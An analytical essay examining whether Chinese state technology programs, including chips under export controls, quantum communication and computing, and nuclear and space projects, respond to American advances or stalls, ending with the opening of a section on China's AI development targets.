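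Estimates of how many AI chips China makes vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year. Press reports said Huawei planned to make about twice that many, and 600,000 of its leading model in 2026. Kessler had a reason to make the controls look effective, and Huawei may not meet its plans. Some of Huawei's output also relied on foreign manufacturing. In October 2024 analysts took apart one of its processors and found a chip made by Taiwan's TSMC, which Huawei had apparently obtained through an intermediary.

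### What the export controls changed

| Date | American or allied measure | Effect in China |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Washington bars American companies from supplying ZTE, a telecommunications company that had violated sanctions | ZTE stops its main operations until Washington lifts the ban in July |
| May 2019 and 2020 | Washington cuts Huawei off from American suppliers, then from any factory that uses American tools | TSMC stops making Huawei's chips in September 2020 |
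| December 2020 | Washington restricts sales to SMIC, above all of tools for 10 nm and below | SMIC turns to older machines for its 7 nm process |
| October 2022 | Washington restricts AI chips, tools for advanced logic and memory chips, and work by Americans in advanced Chinese plants | American engineers leave; Chinese companies lose service and parts |
| 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands restrict advanced tools, including some immersion machines | Chinese companies hurry to buy what they still can |
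| December 2024 | Washington bans sales of high-bandwidth memory to China | AI chip makers live on stockpiles |

The October 2022 controls went furthest because they covered all of China, whereas earlier measures had mostly punished or restricted individual companies.

Chinese state funding for chips began before the American export controls. In 2014 the government planned a national fund of 120 billion yuan, according to DIGITIMES, and it raised about 140 billion. A second fund of roughly 200 billion followed in 2019, which KrASIA describes as a response to tensions with Washington, and a third, of 344 billion, came in May 2024. The controls probably explain some of the size of the later funds rather than their existence, since the roadmap had already recommended second and third funds in 2015. VerWey cites an estimate of $80 billion for provincial and city funds by 2019, and warns that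 the funds overlapped and inflated their investments. Total state-led investment had passed $150 billion by 2024, about three times what the American CHIPS Act set aside for chip production.

The controls did more to change what Chinese companies bought. The 2014 guidelines had already urged state-owned companies and telecommunications and internet providers to choose "secure and reliable" products, the Semiconductor Industry Association notes. Private companies had little reason to follow such advice while better foreign chips were for sale. Huawei, which had been one of TSMC's largest customers, had to take its designs, engineers and orders to SMIC after 2020. Chinese toolmakers also gained customers who would otherwise have bought American machines. In late 2025 Reuters reported that the authorities were requiring chipmakers to use Chinese equipment for at least half of any new capacity,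 the share the roadmap had set for 2020.

China kept pursuing chip self-sufficiency after the United States slightly eased its export controls. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, an AI chip designed to comply with the controls, but it reversed the decision in July. Chinese regulators then summoned Nvidia over supposed security risks and discouraged companies from buying the chip. They would have had less reason to do so if they wanted self-sufficiency only because the United States withheld chips. But they may also have expected another ban, in which case they were still reacting to the United States.

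### Faster in old chips, slower in new ones

The controls probably sped up China's expansion in mature chips. Factories could still buy most of the tools they needed, and worry about further bans gave them a reason to buy early. Chinese spending on chip-making equipment rose from about $28 billion in 2022 to nearly $50 billion in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI. Capacity had already been growing quickly for years and local governments favor new factories, so the controls were not the only cause.

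At 14 and 7 nanometers, the export controls both hurt and helped SMIC. They kept it from getting the EUV machine it had ordered, which would have made it easier to reach 7 nanometers and beyond. But they also brought it Huawei, a demanding customer with thousands of chip designers. Without the controls, SMIC would have had better machines, but Huawei would probably have stayed with TSMC. Chinese companies might then have had better chips than they do now, but with fewer of them made in China.

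Below 7 nanometers, the controls have mostly slowed China. The Commission concludes that they "likely further delayed" advanced chipmaking. Chinese companies would have lagged anyway. In July 2020, before most of the tool restrictions, DIGITIMES put their manufacturing three generations behind. Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* finds that China remains dependent mainly where foreign companies have kept their best technology out of the country, and that upgrading its industry has sometimes made it import more specialized products. Both were true before Washington intervened.

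It is too early to judge how the controls have affected China's progress in chipmaking tools. Chinese toolmakers met 9.6 percent of domestic demand in 2023 by one estimate and 16 percent in late 2024 by another. If they eventually replace ASML and its American counterparts, the controls will have sped up the part of the program that mattered most. In the meantime, Chinese chipmakers use worse tools than they would have bought without the controls.

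The dates, by contrast, were China's own. In 2014, four years before the ZTE ban, officials set targets for 2015, 2020 and 2030, each the last year of a five-year plan. They took the sequence of manufacturing processes from foreign companies. TSMC had started mass production at 28 nanometers in 2011 and at 16 in 2015, so the guidelines' target dates were four or five years behind the leader's. SMIC met the 14-nanometer date with machines it could still buy abroad. It has kept improving its 7-nanometer process since then. But Chinese officials cannot set a reliable date for catching up with TSMC until a Chinese company can make an EUV machine like the one ASML was not allowed to deliver.

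## Quantum technology and the idea of a race

A Chinese chipmaker can measure how far it is behind TSMC. Nobody can do the same for a whole country in quantum technology, yet officials in Washington and Beijing treat it as a contest between them. Quantum technology makes practical use of the odd behavior of very small things, such as single particles of light (photons). It has three branches:

- In quantum communication, a sender transmits an encryption key as single photons, which an eavesdropper cannot read without leaving traces.
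- A quantum computer calculates with qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and makes the paths to wrong answers cancel each other out.
- A quantum sensor measures time, gravity or magnetic fields by the tiny changes they cause in atoms or light.

China leads in quantum communication, trails the United States in computing and roughly matches it in sensing, according to *How Innovative Is China in Quantum?* (Omaar and Makaryan, 2024). Sensors are the closest of the three to military use, but they mostly make existing measurements more precise. MERICS (2024), a German institute that studies China, finds that international competition has focused on communication and computing.

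### Micius and the Beijing–Shanghai line

Quantum key distribution lets two people agree on a secret key. The sender encodes random bits in single photons, and the receiver measures them. They then compare a sample of their results over an ordinary line. An eavesdropper who measures the photons changes some of them, which causes errors in the sample, and the sender and receiver discard the key. Otherwise, they use the rest of the key to encrypt a message, which can travel over any network.

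Distance is the main difficulty. About 1 photon in 100 gets through 100 kilometers of good optical fiber, and the share falls by the same factor with every further 100. Over 1,200 kilometers, 1 in 10²⁴ gets through, so a source emitting a billion photons a second would deliver one about every 30 million years. The amplifiers that strengthen weak signals in ordinary networks would disturb the photons just as an eavesdropper does. Engineers can instead use relay stations along the line that receive the key and send it on, or a satellite, whose photons pass through dense air only in the last few kilometers.

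In quantum technology, Chinese engineers followed both the American pace and their own plans. The work centered on the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) in Hefei, where the physicist Pan Jianwei leads the largest group.

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 2004 | A USTC team sends a key over 125 kilometers, from Beijing to Tianjin |
| 2008–2009 | Experimental network in Hefei; government network in Wuhu |
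| 2011 | The Chinese Academy of Sciences starts the space program that includes the Micius satellite |
| July 2013 | Construction of the Beijing–Shanghai line begins |
| August 2016 | Micius, the first quantum communication satellite, launches |
| 29 September 2017 | The Beijing–Shanghai line opens |
| 2020 | Researchers connect the line to the satellite |
| July 2022 | A second, much smaller satellite, Jinan-1, launches |

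*Vying for Quantum Supremacy* (Federici 2025), a staff paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that within a year of Micius's launch, scientists used the satellite to send encryption keys to the ground about 10²⁰ times as efficiently as a comparable fiber could have. On the day the Beijing–Shanghai line opened, Chinese and Austrian scientists held a video call between Beijing and Vienna, encrypted with keys from the satellite.

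The line is 2,000 kilometers long and has 32 relay stations. The Telegraph's *China builds computer network impenetrable to hackers* (November 2014) reported that it would open in two years, so it opened about ten months late by that estimate. The national network has since grown to about 12,000 kilometers.

### What the Snowden disclosures changed

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the American National Security Agency, revealed how widely it spied, including on China. Pan later connected the Beijing–Shanghai line with these revelations, telling The Telegraph, "We learnt after the Edward Snowden affair that we are always being hacked." Xi Jinping met Pan in July 2013, according to *China's Quantum Ambitions*, an article in a Yale journal. Paul Dabbar, a former American energy official, told Congress in 2023 that China had sped up its quantum programs because of Snowden.

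The dates rule out the strongest version of this claim. The satellite was in the Academy's program two years before the leaks. Construction of the line began one month after them, according to PostQuantum, a consultant's website, but a 2,000-kilometer line takes longer than a month to plan and fund. China Daily reports that officials had already used a quantum hotline to run the 2009 military parade. Federici points out that Chinese companies' patent applications for quantum key distribution doubled between 2012 and 2013, but they only rose from under 20 to nearly 40, and many of the 2013 applications must describe earlier work.

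Snowden more plausibly influenced what came afterwards. Scientists in the program expected the leaks to "definitely speed up" the move to quantum communication, according to a press report that the blog thegipster (2013) reposted as *Quantum communications system was used at Party Congress in Beijing*. Guo Guangcan, another USTC physicist, used the leaks to promote the technology. The government had rejected his applications for national funding three times before 2001. In November 2013 he told a Chinese newspaper that quantum keys would stop eavesdropping on optical fiber, and the technology soon became a higher government priority, as The Wire China (2025) recounts. Three years later the leadership made quantum technology one of its national megaprojects.

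Chinese leaders were therefore reacting to American spying rather than to an American quantum network. The physicists had a technology ready and could use the leaks to argue for it.

### Why the United States did not build a network

The NSA advises against quantum key distribution for national security systems because the technology has limits and needs special equipment. It prefers post-quantum cryptography, encryption methods that run on ordinary computers and rely on mathematical problems that quantum computers are not expected to solve. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first standards for these methods in August 2024.

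The Chinese line illustrates one of the NSA's worries. Each relay station has to decrypt the key and encrypt it again, so anyone who controls a station can read it. The laws of physics protect the photons only between stations, and the stations themselves depend on physical security. Over long distances, Micius also served mainly as a relay that users had to trust.

American investors also showed little interest in quantum communication. RAND (2022), an American research organization, counted $1.27 billion of venture capital in companies working on quantum computing by June 2021, and $25 million in those working on quantum communication. Companies active in both fields are included in both totals. China had no large American program to keep up with, yet it kept expanding its quantum communication network for more than a decade. This is good evidence that a Chinese technology program can continue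 without an American one to follow. It is weaker evidence that the network was worth building, since most users will get the same protection from a software update if post-quantum cryptography holds up.

### Quantum advantage, claim by claim

Quantum advantage means that a quantum computer has completed a defined task that no ordinary computer can complete in a reasonable time. The task need not be useful, and the tasks in the table below are not.

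Google and the USTC group have both used random circuit sampling. Physicists apply a random series of operations to the qubits, measure them to get a string of zeros and ones, and repeat this many times. Some strings come up more often than others, and the most direct way to predict which is to track 2ⁿ numbers for *n* qubits. For 53 qubits that is about 9 million billion numbers, and each further qubit doubles the total.

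The USTC group has also used Gaussian boson sampling, in which physicists send specially prepared light through a network of optical paths and count the photons leaving each exit. The time an ordinary computer needs to predict the pattern of counts grows exponentially with the number of photons.

| Date | Machine | Task and size | Time taken | Claimed time on a supercomputer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
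| October 2019 | Sycamore (Google) | Random circuits, 53 qubits | 200 seconds | 10,000 years |
| December 2020 | Jiuzhang (USTC) | Photons, up to 76 | 200 seconds | 0.6 to 2.5 billion years, depending on the supercomputer |
| June 2021 | Zuchongzhi (USTC) | Random circuits, 56 of 66 qubits | 1.2 hours | At least 8 years |
| December 2024 | Willow (Google) | Random circuits, 105-qubit processor | Under 5 minutes | 10²⁵ years |
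| December 2024 | Zuchongzhi 3.0 (USTC) | Random circuits, 83 of 105 qubits | A few hundred seconds | Billions of years |
| May 2026 | Jiuzhang 4.0 (USTC) | Photons, up to 3,050 | 25 microseconds | More than 10⁴² years |

The last column is out of date. IBM replied to Google in 2019 that a supercomputer could store all the numbers on its disks and finish the task in two and a half days. Physicists at the Chinese Academy of Sciences later completed it in about 15 hours with 512 graphics processors.

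The Zuchongzhi team's estimate also undercuts Google's. *Strong quantum computational advantage using a superconducting quantum processor* (2021) estimates that the team's task is 100 to 1,000 times harder for a classical computer than Google's, but would still take only 8 years. By that measure, Google's task would have taken between 3 and 30 days. Simulation methods had improved that much in less than two years.

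Faster simulation on ordinary computers has also weakened the claims made for the photon experiments. In 2022 researchers in Bristol and London found methods that made earlier experiments about a billion times faster to simulate. That speedup would cut the lower estimate for simulating the first Jiuzhang from 0.6 billion years to about seven months. Other researchers exploited photon loss, because the more photons an experiment loses, the more its light behaves like ordinary light, which is easy to simulate. The Jiuzhang 4.0 team tested its result against such a method and concluded that the advantage holds. No outside group had reproduced the experiment when the result appeared, according to Tech Times' *China's Jiuzhang 4.0 Photonic Processor Outpaces El Capitan by Tredecillion Years* (2026).

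### Whether the Chinese results follow at a steady distance

The intervals between American and Chinese claims in the table vary. The USTC group made its first claim on random circuits 20 months after Google's, and its next big claim in the same month as Google's Willow. Neither team could have built a processor in response to the other's within a month, and the Chinese physicists compared their results with an older Google experiment on 67 qubits, which they had surpassed. Jiuzhang, which used photons, had no earlier American claim to follow. The next team to claim an advantage with photons, in 2022, worked for the Canadian company Xanadu.

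Google influenced the direction of the Chinese work. The Zuchongzhi team chose the same task as Google and measured its machine against Google's Sycamore. Federici thinks that Google's 2019 announcement and American sanctions on Huawei and on Chinese supercomputing laboratories also gave Beijing a sense of urgency.

The effect on funding is harder to establish. China had announced its quantum megaproject in 2016, three years before Google's claim. In 2021 Lu Chaoyang, who helps lead the Jiuzhang work, complained that he was "still waiting for the real money" because not all Chinese scientists were convinced. *Establishing a New Benchmark in Quantum Computational Advantage* (2024), the Zuchongzhi 3.0 paper, lists a grant from the national quantum program whose number begins with 2021. Large grants may therefore have started around 2021. That was two years after Google's announcement and the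 first year of the fourteenth five-year plan, so the date fits both a reaction to Google and a domestic timetable.

Chinese physicists had their own reasons for choosing showy milestones. One member of the USTC team told the American Physical Society that the final goal was a fault-tolerant computer, one that corrects its own errors, but that the team wanted earlier results to show the government and funding agencies. He called this *yantu xiadan*, "laying eggs along the way".

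Sampling records are also a poor measure of how good a country's computers are in everyday use. Origin Quantum, the company Guo co-founded, put a 72-qubit machine online in January 2024. Brian Siegelwax, who tests quantum computers for a newsletter, found that it made more errors than its rivals and had one user in line, while IBM's machines often have hundreds. Analysts at SCSP, an American think tank, estimate that American organizations have deployed 39 to 73 quantum computers and Chinese organizations 15 to 18, according to Odessa Record's *Mapping the U.S.-China Quantum Competition*.

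Chinese machines also depend on imported parts, especially for the refrigerators that keep superconducting qubits near absolute zero. The United States put Origin Quantum and USTC under export restrictions, and several European governments now require permits for such equipment. Days after the American restrictions, Origin Quantum announced that it could make a wiring component it had bought from Japan. The company must have started that work well before the restrictions, so they cannot have prompted it.

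### Where the 15 billion dollars come from

McKinsey's *Betting big on quantum*, which summarizes the consulting firm's 2022 findings, put Chinese public funding at $15.3 billion, eight times what the United States had pledged and more than double the total for EU governments. Officials and research institutes have repeated the figure since.

McKinsey's $15.3 billion figure counts announced funding, not actual spending. According to PostQuantum's *The $15.3 Billion Number That Everyone Cites and Nobody Can Verify*, McKinsey drew on press searches and interviews and has not explained how it calculated the total. Chinese governments often announce more than they pay out, and several levels of government may announce the same money.

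One doubtful component may account for most of it. Many articles state that China spent $10 billion on its national quantum laboratory in Hefei. The provincial government put the first phase at less than $1 billion, and MERICS gives 7 billion yuan, or about $1 billion. RAND's researchers found no Chinese source for the larger number and suspect a translation error. The Chinese word *yi* means 100 million, and mistaking it for a billion makes a sum ten times too large. The $10 billion is probably part of McKinsey's total, though this is unproven. If it is, correcting it would reduce the total to roughly $6 billion.

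Lu thinks the real sum is lower still. He told an interviewer in 2023 that he had no idea how the $15 billion rumor began and that the actual money was "maybe 25 percent of that", or just under $4 billion. That is about the same as American public spending, which was $3.7 billion according to Breaking Defense (2024). Lu works at the center of the program, but he may not know what the armed forces, provinces and state companies spend, and a scientist who wants more money has a reason to call the present amount small.

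Larger figures for Chinese quantum spending also circulate. MERICS traced a claim of $150 billion to McKinsey but could not verify it. In 2025 the Chinese government announced a venture fund of 1 trillion yuan (about $138 billion), which some American politicians cite when they discuss quantum spending. The fund also covers AI, chips, hydrogen and other fields, and its managers have not published quantum's share.

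Private investment in quantum technology is larger in the United States than in China. RAND found $1.28 billion of venture capital in American quantum start-ups by mid-2021 and $44 million in Chinese ones. The American total includes $256 million for a company whose parent is Canadian, but without it the ratio is still more than 20 to 1. Alibaba and Baidu have since closed their quantum laboratories. State investors partly fill the gap, and in 2022 Origin Quantum raised about $148 million, mostly from them. Investment in China has picked up since quantum technology appeared in the fifteenth five-year plan. MERICS counted 3.2 billion yuan in the first three months of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

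China's public spending could therefore be about equal to that of the United States or several times as much. The available figures are too uncertain to tell which, so they can't reliably show whether China speeds up when the United States does.

### How China shaped the American program

China's influence on American quantum policy is much better documented than American influence on Chinese quantum policy. In October 2017, weeks after the video call between Beijing and Vienna, the House science committee held a hearing on quantum technology. A committee aide later told the American Institute of Physics (AIP) that the hearing had shown that American research lacked the strategic focus of recent Chinese and European efforts. The members concluded that they needed a government-wide program.

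President Trump signed the *National Quantum Initiative Act* on 21 December 2018. It authorized up to $1.2 billion over five years, provided for new research centers, and set up a White House office to coordinate the work. The act mainly supported research and, unlike the Chinese program, did not include a national communication network.

China was more prominent when the law came up for renewal. Before a hearing in June 2023, the House Science Committee (2023) listed among its main questions whether the United States was "keeping pace with China". Dabbar, who had co-founded a company that works on quantum networks, proposed that the energy department and NASA build a quantum satellite program together, and stressed that China already had such a satellite.

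At a later hearing Representative Zoe Lofgren said that China had invested more than four times as much as the United States in 2024, according to New Kerala's *US Quantum Leadership at Risk as China Accelerates R&D Spending*. McKinsey's disputed $15.3 billion is also just over four times the American $3.7 billion, so that figure may have reached the debate over American budgets. In November 2025 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission cited China's funding and secrecy when it asked Congress to adopt a "Quantum First" goal for 2030 (König, 2025). If Congress agrees, an American quantum program will have a deadline chosen with China in mind.

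### How well the word "race" fits

The best argument for calling quantum technology a race is code-breaking. A large enough quantum computer could break the encryption that protects most of the internet, and spies can already collect encrypted messages to read later. Whoever builds such a machine first could read a great deal before others finish changing their encryption. The rivalry is real because governments on both sides believe this and watch each other's results.

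But being first matters much less in the other branches. If one country uses post-quantum cryptography and another builds a quantum network, both may succeed in protecting their messages. The Quantum Insider's *No, China Isn't a Decade Ahead of The U.S. in Quantum Computing* (2024) points out that research does not advance along a line, so no one can measure a country's lead in years.

Expecting a race also makes people quicker to believe exaggerated claims. In October 2024 newspapers reported that Chinese scientists had broken military-grade encryption with a quantum computer. The scientists had used a machine from the Canadian company D-Wave to attack weakened versions of the encryption, which ordinary computers could already attack. The security expert Schneier (2024) rejected the story in *No, the Chinese Have Not Broken Modern Encryption Systems*, yet MERICS repeated a version of it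 two months later. People on both sides gain from such alarms. Olivier Ezratty, who wrote a textbook on quantum technologies, told The Wire China that American consultants exaggerate the Chinese threat because it justifies more investment at home. The Chinese company Origin Quantum displayed the American sanction against it on its social media profile as a mark of pride.

The idea of a race between two countries also leaves out Europe, where much of the Chinese program began. Pan took his doctorate in Vienna with Anton Zeilinger, who later won a Nobel Prize, and Zeilinger's colleagues were on the other end of the Micius video call. If American physicists had stopped publishing around 2005, Pan's group could still have learned in Austria and Germany much of what it needed for the satellite. Since 2020, however, joint papers with European researchers have declined, and MERICS reports that Pan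 apparently can no longer travel abroad.

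## What the programs have in common and where they differ

American actions influenced all six Chinese programs but rarely changed their dates. In the table below, the bombs and crewed spaceflight each have two rows because the dates of their parts came about in different ways.

| Program | Trigger | Who set the date | Planned and actual date | When the American effort stalled or sped up | Bottleneck |
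|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | American nuclear threats in 1954–55, on top of Mao's earlier interest | Nuclear ministry in 1962, with Mao's approval | 1964 or early 1965; October 1964 | Test halt of 1958 and treaty of 1963 changed nothing | Enriched uranium |
| Hydrogen bomb | Follow-on to the atomic bomb | Nuclear ministry in 1965, under pressure from Mao | 1968; June 1967 | No American stall; designers hurried to beat France | A workable design |
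| Larger nuclear arsenal | Probably doubts that a small force would survive an attack | Probably Xi Jinping, 2015–16 | No published date; about 620 warheads in 2026 | Flat during American cuts; grew later | Long-range missiles, later perhaps plutonium |
| Space station | Lobbying by scientists and space officials | Party leadership in 1992 | 2020; October 2022 | Work continued while no American craft carried crews | Heavy rocket |
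| Lunar landing | Next step after the station; perhaps Artemis | Crewed space program, announced in 2023 | Before 2030; not yet due | Date unchanged as NASA slipped from 2025 to 2028 | Rocket and lander, both unflown |
| Hypersonic gliders | Probably American missile defenses and Asian bases | Unknown | Unknown; in service in 2020 | Seven flights during the American lull | Money and test facilities until the 2010s |
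| Chips | Leaders' wish for a domestic industry | State Council in 2014, advisory committee in 2015 | 14 nm by 2020, met; 49% of demand by 2020, about 16% | Export controls brought domestic orders but withheld machines | EUV lithography |
| Quantum network | Physicists, some trained in Europe | Chinese Academy of Sciences and the physicists | Beijing–Shanghai line in late 2016; September 2017 | Grew without an American counterpart; gained priority after Snowden | Photon loss in fiber |

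### Starts, directions and dates

The programs differ most in what started them. American threats did much to start the bomb program, and American weapons probably did the same for the gliders and the larger arsenal. Scientists and officials lobbied for the space station and the quantum network. Chips were already one of the emergency fields in the twelve-year science plan of 1956.

Foreign technology leaders strongly influenced what Chinese engineers built. Chip planners copied the order of TSMC's manufacturing processes, space scientists chose a station because great powers had them, and the Zuchongzhi physicists adopted Google's test problem. But Chinese planners often chose a version that suited their resources or the enemies they faced, such as a lunar landing without refueling or a regional-range glider. The quantum network is the main exception to the foreign influence, since no other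 country had built one on that scale.

Chinese officials and engineers set every date whose origin is on record, usually based on an estimate of how long the work would take or the end of a planning period. The designers of China's hydrogen bomb moved their test to an earlier date because of France, and the lunar date may have been moved up because of the American Artemis program.

China met the engineering targets in the table within about two years of their planned dates but missed its market-share targets for chips by a wide margin. A ministry can concentrate people and materials on one machine, but it has less control over what thousands of companies buy. The C919 airliner, which needed customers and safety certificates, reached its first customer six years late.

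### When American efforts stalled

Six American efforts have stalled or shrunk since 1978 while China had some kind of counterpart:

- Carter postponed the neutron bomb in 1978.
- The Clinton administration ended the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1993.
- The United States cut its warheads by three quarters between 1990 and 2010.
- No American spacecraft carried a crew into orbit between 2011 and 2020.
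- The Pentagon nearly stopped flying gliders between 2011 and 2017.
- NASA has postponed its lunar landing three times since 2023.

No Chinese program is known to have slowed down because an American one did, and there is little sign that Chinese leaders sped any up to take advantage of an American pause. China flew its gliders most often during the American lull, but its specialists doubted that the Americans had really given up.

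Chinese weapon designers did once hurry because of a possible halt elsewhere, asking in 1986 for faster nuclear testing before a test ban could take effect. They faced a deadline because the ban would have applied to China too, which is not the case with an American pause that leaves China free to continue.

### When American pressure grew

Chinese officials often responded to American pressure. After Reagan announced his missile defense program, Chinese scientists proposed the 863 Program. The Snowden leaks helped quantum physicists win higher priority for their work, and export controls led Huawei to move orders to SMIC. In these cases the pressure changed budgets, priorities and customers, but published dates mostly did not change.

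So American pressure speeds up Chinese programs more than American stalls slow them down. One reason may be that pressure gives a program's supporters an argument for more money, while a stall gives its opponents a weaker argument for cuts, because by then the institutes exist and their staff want to continue. Similarly, Chinese regulators did not relax when Washington let Nvidia sell the H20 chip to China again in 2025.

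The sources may exaggerate the difference. Scientists who won funding by pointing to an American threat like to tell the story, but officials rarely write about cutting a budget because a rival had lost interest.

Pressure can also slow a program down. Washington pressed the Dutch government to keep EUV machines out of China, which gave China more reason to make advanced chips but also made them harder to make. The Soviet withdrawal had the same two effects on the bomb program.

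### Arms races and catching up

The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson devised the best-known model of an arms race in the 1930s. In it, a country's stock of arms *x* changes each year by

*k* × *y* − *a* × *x* + *g*,

where *y* is the rival's stock, *k* is how strongly the country reacts to it, *a* is the burden of keeping up its own arms, and *g* stands for grievances that exist whatever the rival does. If *y* stays constant, *x* settles at the level where this change is zero, (*k* × *y* + *g*) / *a*. For each warhead the rival gives up, the country should eventually give up *k*/*a* warheads. Between 1990 and 2010 the American stockpile shrank by 16,300 warheads and the Chinese one grew by about 10. On those figures *k*/*a* was about zero.

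The model fits better if *y* stands for American interceptors and precision missiles, which did grow. But if we can choose *y* after seeing the result, the model can fit almost any arsenal. It also doesn't account for bottlenecks.

The economics of catching up is more about ability than motive. In 1966 the American economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps proposed a model in which a follower's speed depends on how far behind the leader it is and how well educated its people are.

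Suppose the leader is at 100 and the follower at 60, and the follower closes a tenth of the gap each year. If the leader advances by 4 a year, so does the follower, which stays 40 behind and matches the leader's pace although nobody decided that it should. If the leader stops at 100, the follower still gains 4 in the first year, then 3.6, then 3.2. After ten years it has gained about 26, compared with 40 if the leader had kept advancing. An outsider would hardly see a slowdown in the first year or two.

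This model fits the bomb program after 1960, when China lost Soviet help but kept several thousand trained people and continued more slowly. It also fits SMIC's 7-nanometer process, because TSMC had already shown that multiple patterning worked. It fits the hydrogen bomb poorly, because the Americans kept the two-stage design secret and Chinese designers therefore gained little from being far behind.

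In *How China's Defense Innovation System Is Advancing the Country's Military Technological Rise* (2018), Tai Ming Cheung, an American specialist on China's defense industry, calls the Chinese approach of the preceding decades "absorptive", meaning that engineers acquired foreign technology, took it apart and adapted it. He explains that this carries little risk because the leader has already mapped out the path, and that it saves money and time. He thinks aviation, naval shipbuilding and some precision missiles gained the most from it. The table omits warships and combat aircraft, so the six programs probably understate how much Chinese weapons makers have relied on foreign work.

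### Weapons scientists and foreign threats

The American political scientist Evan Feigenbaum gives the military and its scientists a central role. According to the summary in the Belfer Center's *China's Techno-Warriors*, he argues that a military approach to development became part of Chinese leaders' ideology and of their choices about security and the economy. In 1987 the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen told colleagues to prepare for a century of "intellectual warfare".

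Scientists can use a foreign advance to ask for money, which helps to explain who got programs started. Four weapons and space scientists wrote the letter that led to the 863 Program, and two of the men behind the hydrogen bomb secured faster testing in 1986. Scientists have no reason to bring up a foreign failure, which may also explain why programs survived and stalls abroad had so little effect on them.

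But the scientists did not always agree among themselves or get their way. Some designers objected to the neutron bomb, and political leaders overruled many scientists in 1956. Much of the evidence also comes from the scientists' own memoirs, which naturally give them a large role.

Cheung puts more weight on the outside world. He sees "a direct causal relationship" between the threats China faces and how hard its defense industry innovates. His examples since 1990 are the American victory in the 1991 Gulf War, the tensions over Taiwan from the mid-1990s, and the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. But he considers sustained support from the top leaders even more important, because only they can settle disputes between ministries and guarantee funding.

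The two causes are hard to separate. Cheung measures threat by the conclusions of official documents such as the national military strategy, and the leaders who approve those documents also approve the budgets. Some decisions also came at quiet times, such as Deng's approval of the 863 Program in 1986, when he expected a long peace.

Aum and Wang (2024) hypothesize in *Insecurity and Ambition* that China tries harder to innovate when it faces greater threats from abroad than at home. The Cultural Revolution would be a hard case for this hypothesis because the hydrogen bomb came early even though the leadership was preoccupied with enemies inside the Party, although the first crewed space program stalled.

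*Back to the Future* (Cheung 2025) describes a broad militarization in which Beijing mobilizes large parts of the economy for possible armed conflict. If Cheung is right, a general sense of danger now supports many programs at once, so it is harder to attribute the speed of any one of them to a particular American move.

Threats are probably the best explanation for when leaders agree to fund a program. The scientists' influence better explains what leaders are asked to fund and why they rarely stop, and the gap with the leading country helps explain how fast the work goes.

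### Programs that did not last

All six programs survived long enough to have a record of results. A program that Beijing dropped because the Americans dropped theirs would probably not be in the table. This matters most for the conclusion about American stalls and less for the dates, because a program that survives can still be late.

Engineers in Shanghai began work on the Y-10 airliner in August 1970, with the Boeing 707 as their model, and it first flew in September 1980. Aviamuseum's *45 years of China's first jet airliner, the Y-10* (2025) recounts that they used American engines because their own was not ready. The plane flew to Lhasa seven times, but work had largely stopped by 1982, according to Xinmin Weekly (2022). SHINE's *China aviation history* dates the end of the program to 1985, and China Daily's *Landing in Shanghai* (2017) dates it to 1986. Some of the engineers later designed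 refrigerators, electric fans and minibuses.

The Pudong government's *Y-10 to be exhibited to the public in Pudong* (2017) attributes the Y-10's failure to a lack of technology and money, and SHINE blames problems that engineers could not solve without foreign expertise. Xinmin Weekly adds that the national airline did not want the plane. It had doubts about the plane's safety and operating costs, and pilots needed unusual strength to work the controls. Chinese airlines could also buy modern jets abroad.

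American companies contributed to the plane's end by selling better planes, though no American airliner program had stalled and no American threat had faded. In 1992 the American manufacturer McDonnell Douglas agreed to sell China 40 jets that workers in Shanghai would assemble from kits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *McDonnell Sells China 40 Jets in $1-Billion Deal* (1992). China gave up that project too. The aviation journalist Paul Lewis reported that China told Boeing, which had taken over McDonnell Douglas, to stop after shipping parts for three aircraft. Talks with Airbus about another airliner had just collapsed. In 2008 China founded the company that builds the C919.

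SMIC, too, won Huawei's business only after Washington had cut Huawei off from a better foreign supplier.

Other programs ended for domestic reasons, as the first crewed space program did. Planners cancelled the H-8 bomber in 1971, after moving much of its staff and money to the Y-10. The J-13 fighter lost to a rival Chinese design after about twenty years.

China's missile defense program is a possible exception. It began in the 1960s, and the government ended it around 1980, four years after the United States shut down its only missile defense site. The timing is consistent with a reaction to the American shutdown, but Deng's government was also cutting military spending at the time, which could explain the decision on its own.

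China gave up both missile defense and the Y-10 between about 1980 and 1986, when its relations with Washington were unusually good. Those relations may have made costly technological independence seem less urgent. If so, the United States influenced both decisions through trade and diplomacy, not through the pace of its own programs.

### How much six programs can prove

If each American stall had a 39 percent chance of slowing its Chinese counterpart, six stalls in a row would still pass without a slowdown about one time in twenty (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). Statisticians would usually reject only chances higher than 39 percent, so a chance of one in three is compatible with the record.

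The six stalls were also not independent. The same planning system was behind all the Chinese programs, and three of the stalls came after 2010, under the same few leaders. If the six amount to only three separate cases, the limit rises to 63 percent. Some of the Chinese programs were also only loose counterparts to the American ones. The 863 Program, for example, had little to do with missile defense.

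Closed records weaken the evidence further. No published Chinese document explains why China built the gliders or the silo fields, so accounts of both rely on foreign sensors, satellite images and inference. The record is better for the early bombs, crewed spaceflight and chips, for which historians have archives, memoirs or targets published in advance.

Within these limits, the six programs suggest that when the Chinese state pays for a program and is its main customer, an American stall is unlikely to slow it within a few years. The only evidence on technologies that companies develop and sell to paying customers comes from chips and the airliners. In both, what American companies were willing or allowed to sell made a large difference.

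## China's own AI plans and its answer to American calls to slow down

China's frontier AI models come from companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, so AI is more like chips and airliners than bombs or spacecraft. The state has had AI goals with deadlines since 2017, but few of them concern how capable the best models should be.

### What the targets count

The State Council issued its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. In August 2025 it added targets for AI Plus, a campaign to spread AI through the economy and government. Every date in the table except 2027 is the last year of a five-year plan.

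| Document | Date | Goal | Measurable target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 plan | 2020 | Keep up with the world's advanced level overall | Core AI industry above 150 billion yuan |
| 2017 plan | 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and uses | Core AI industry above 400 billion yuan |
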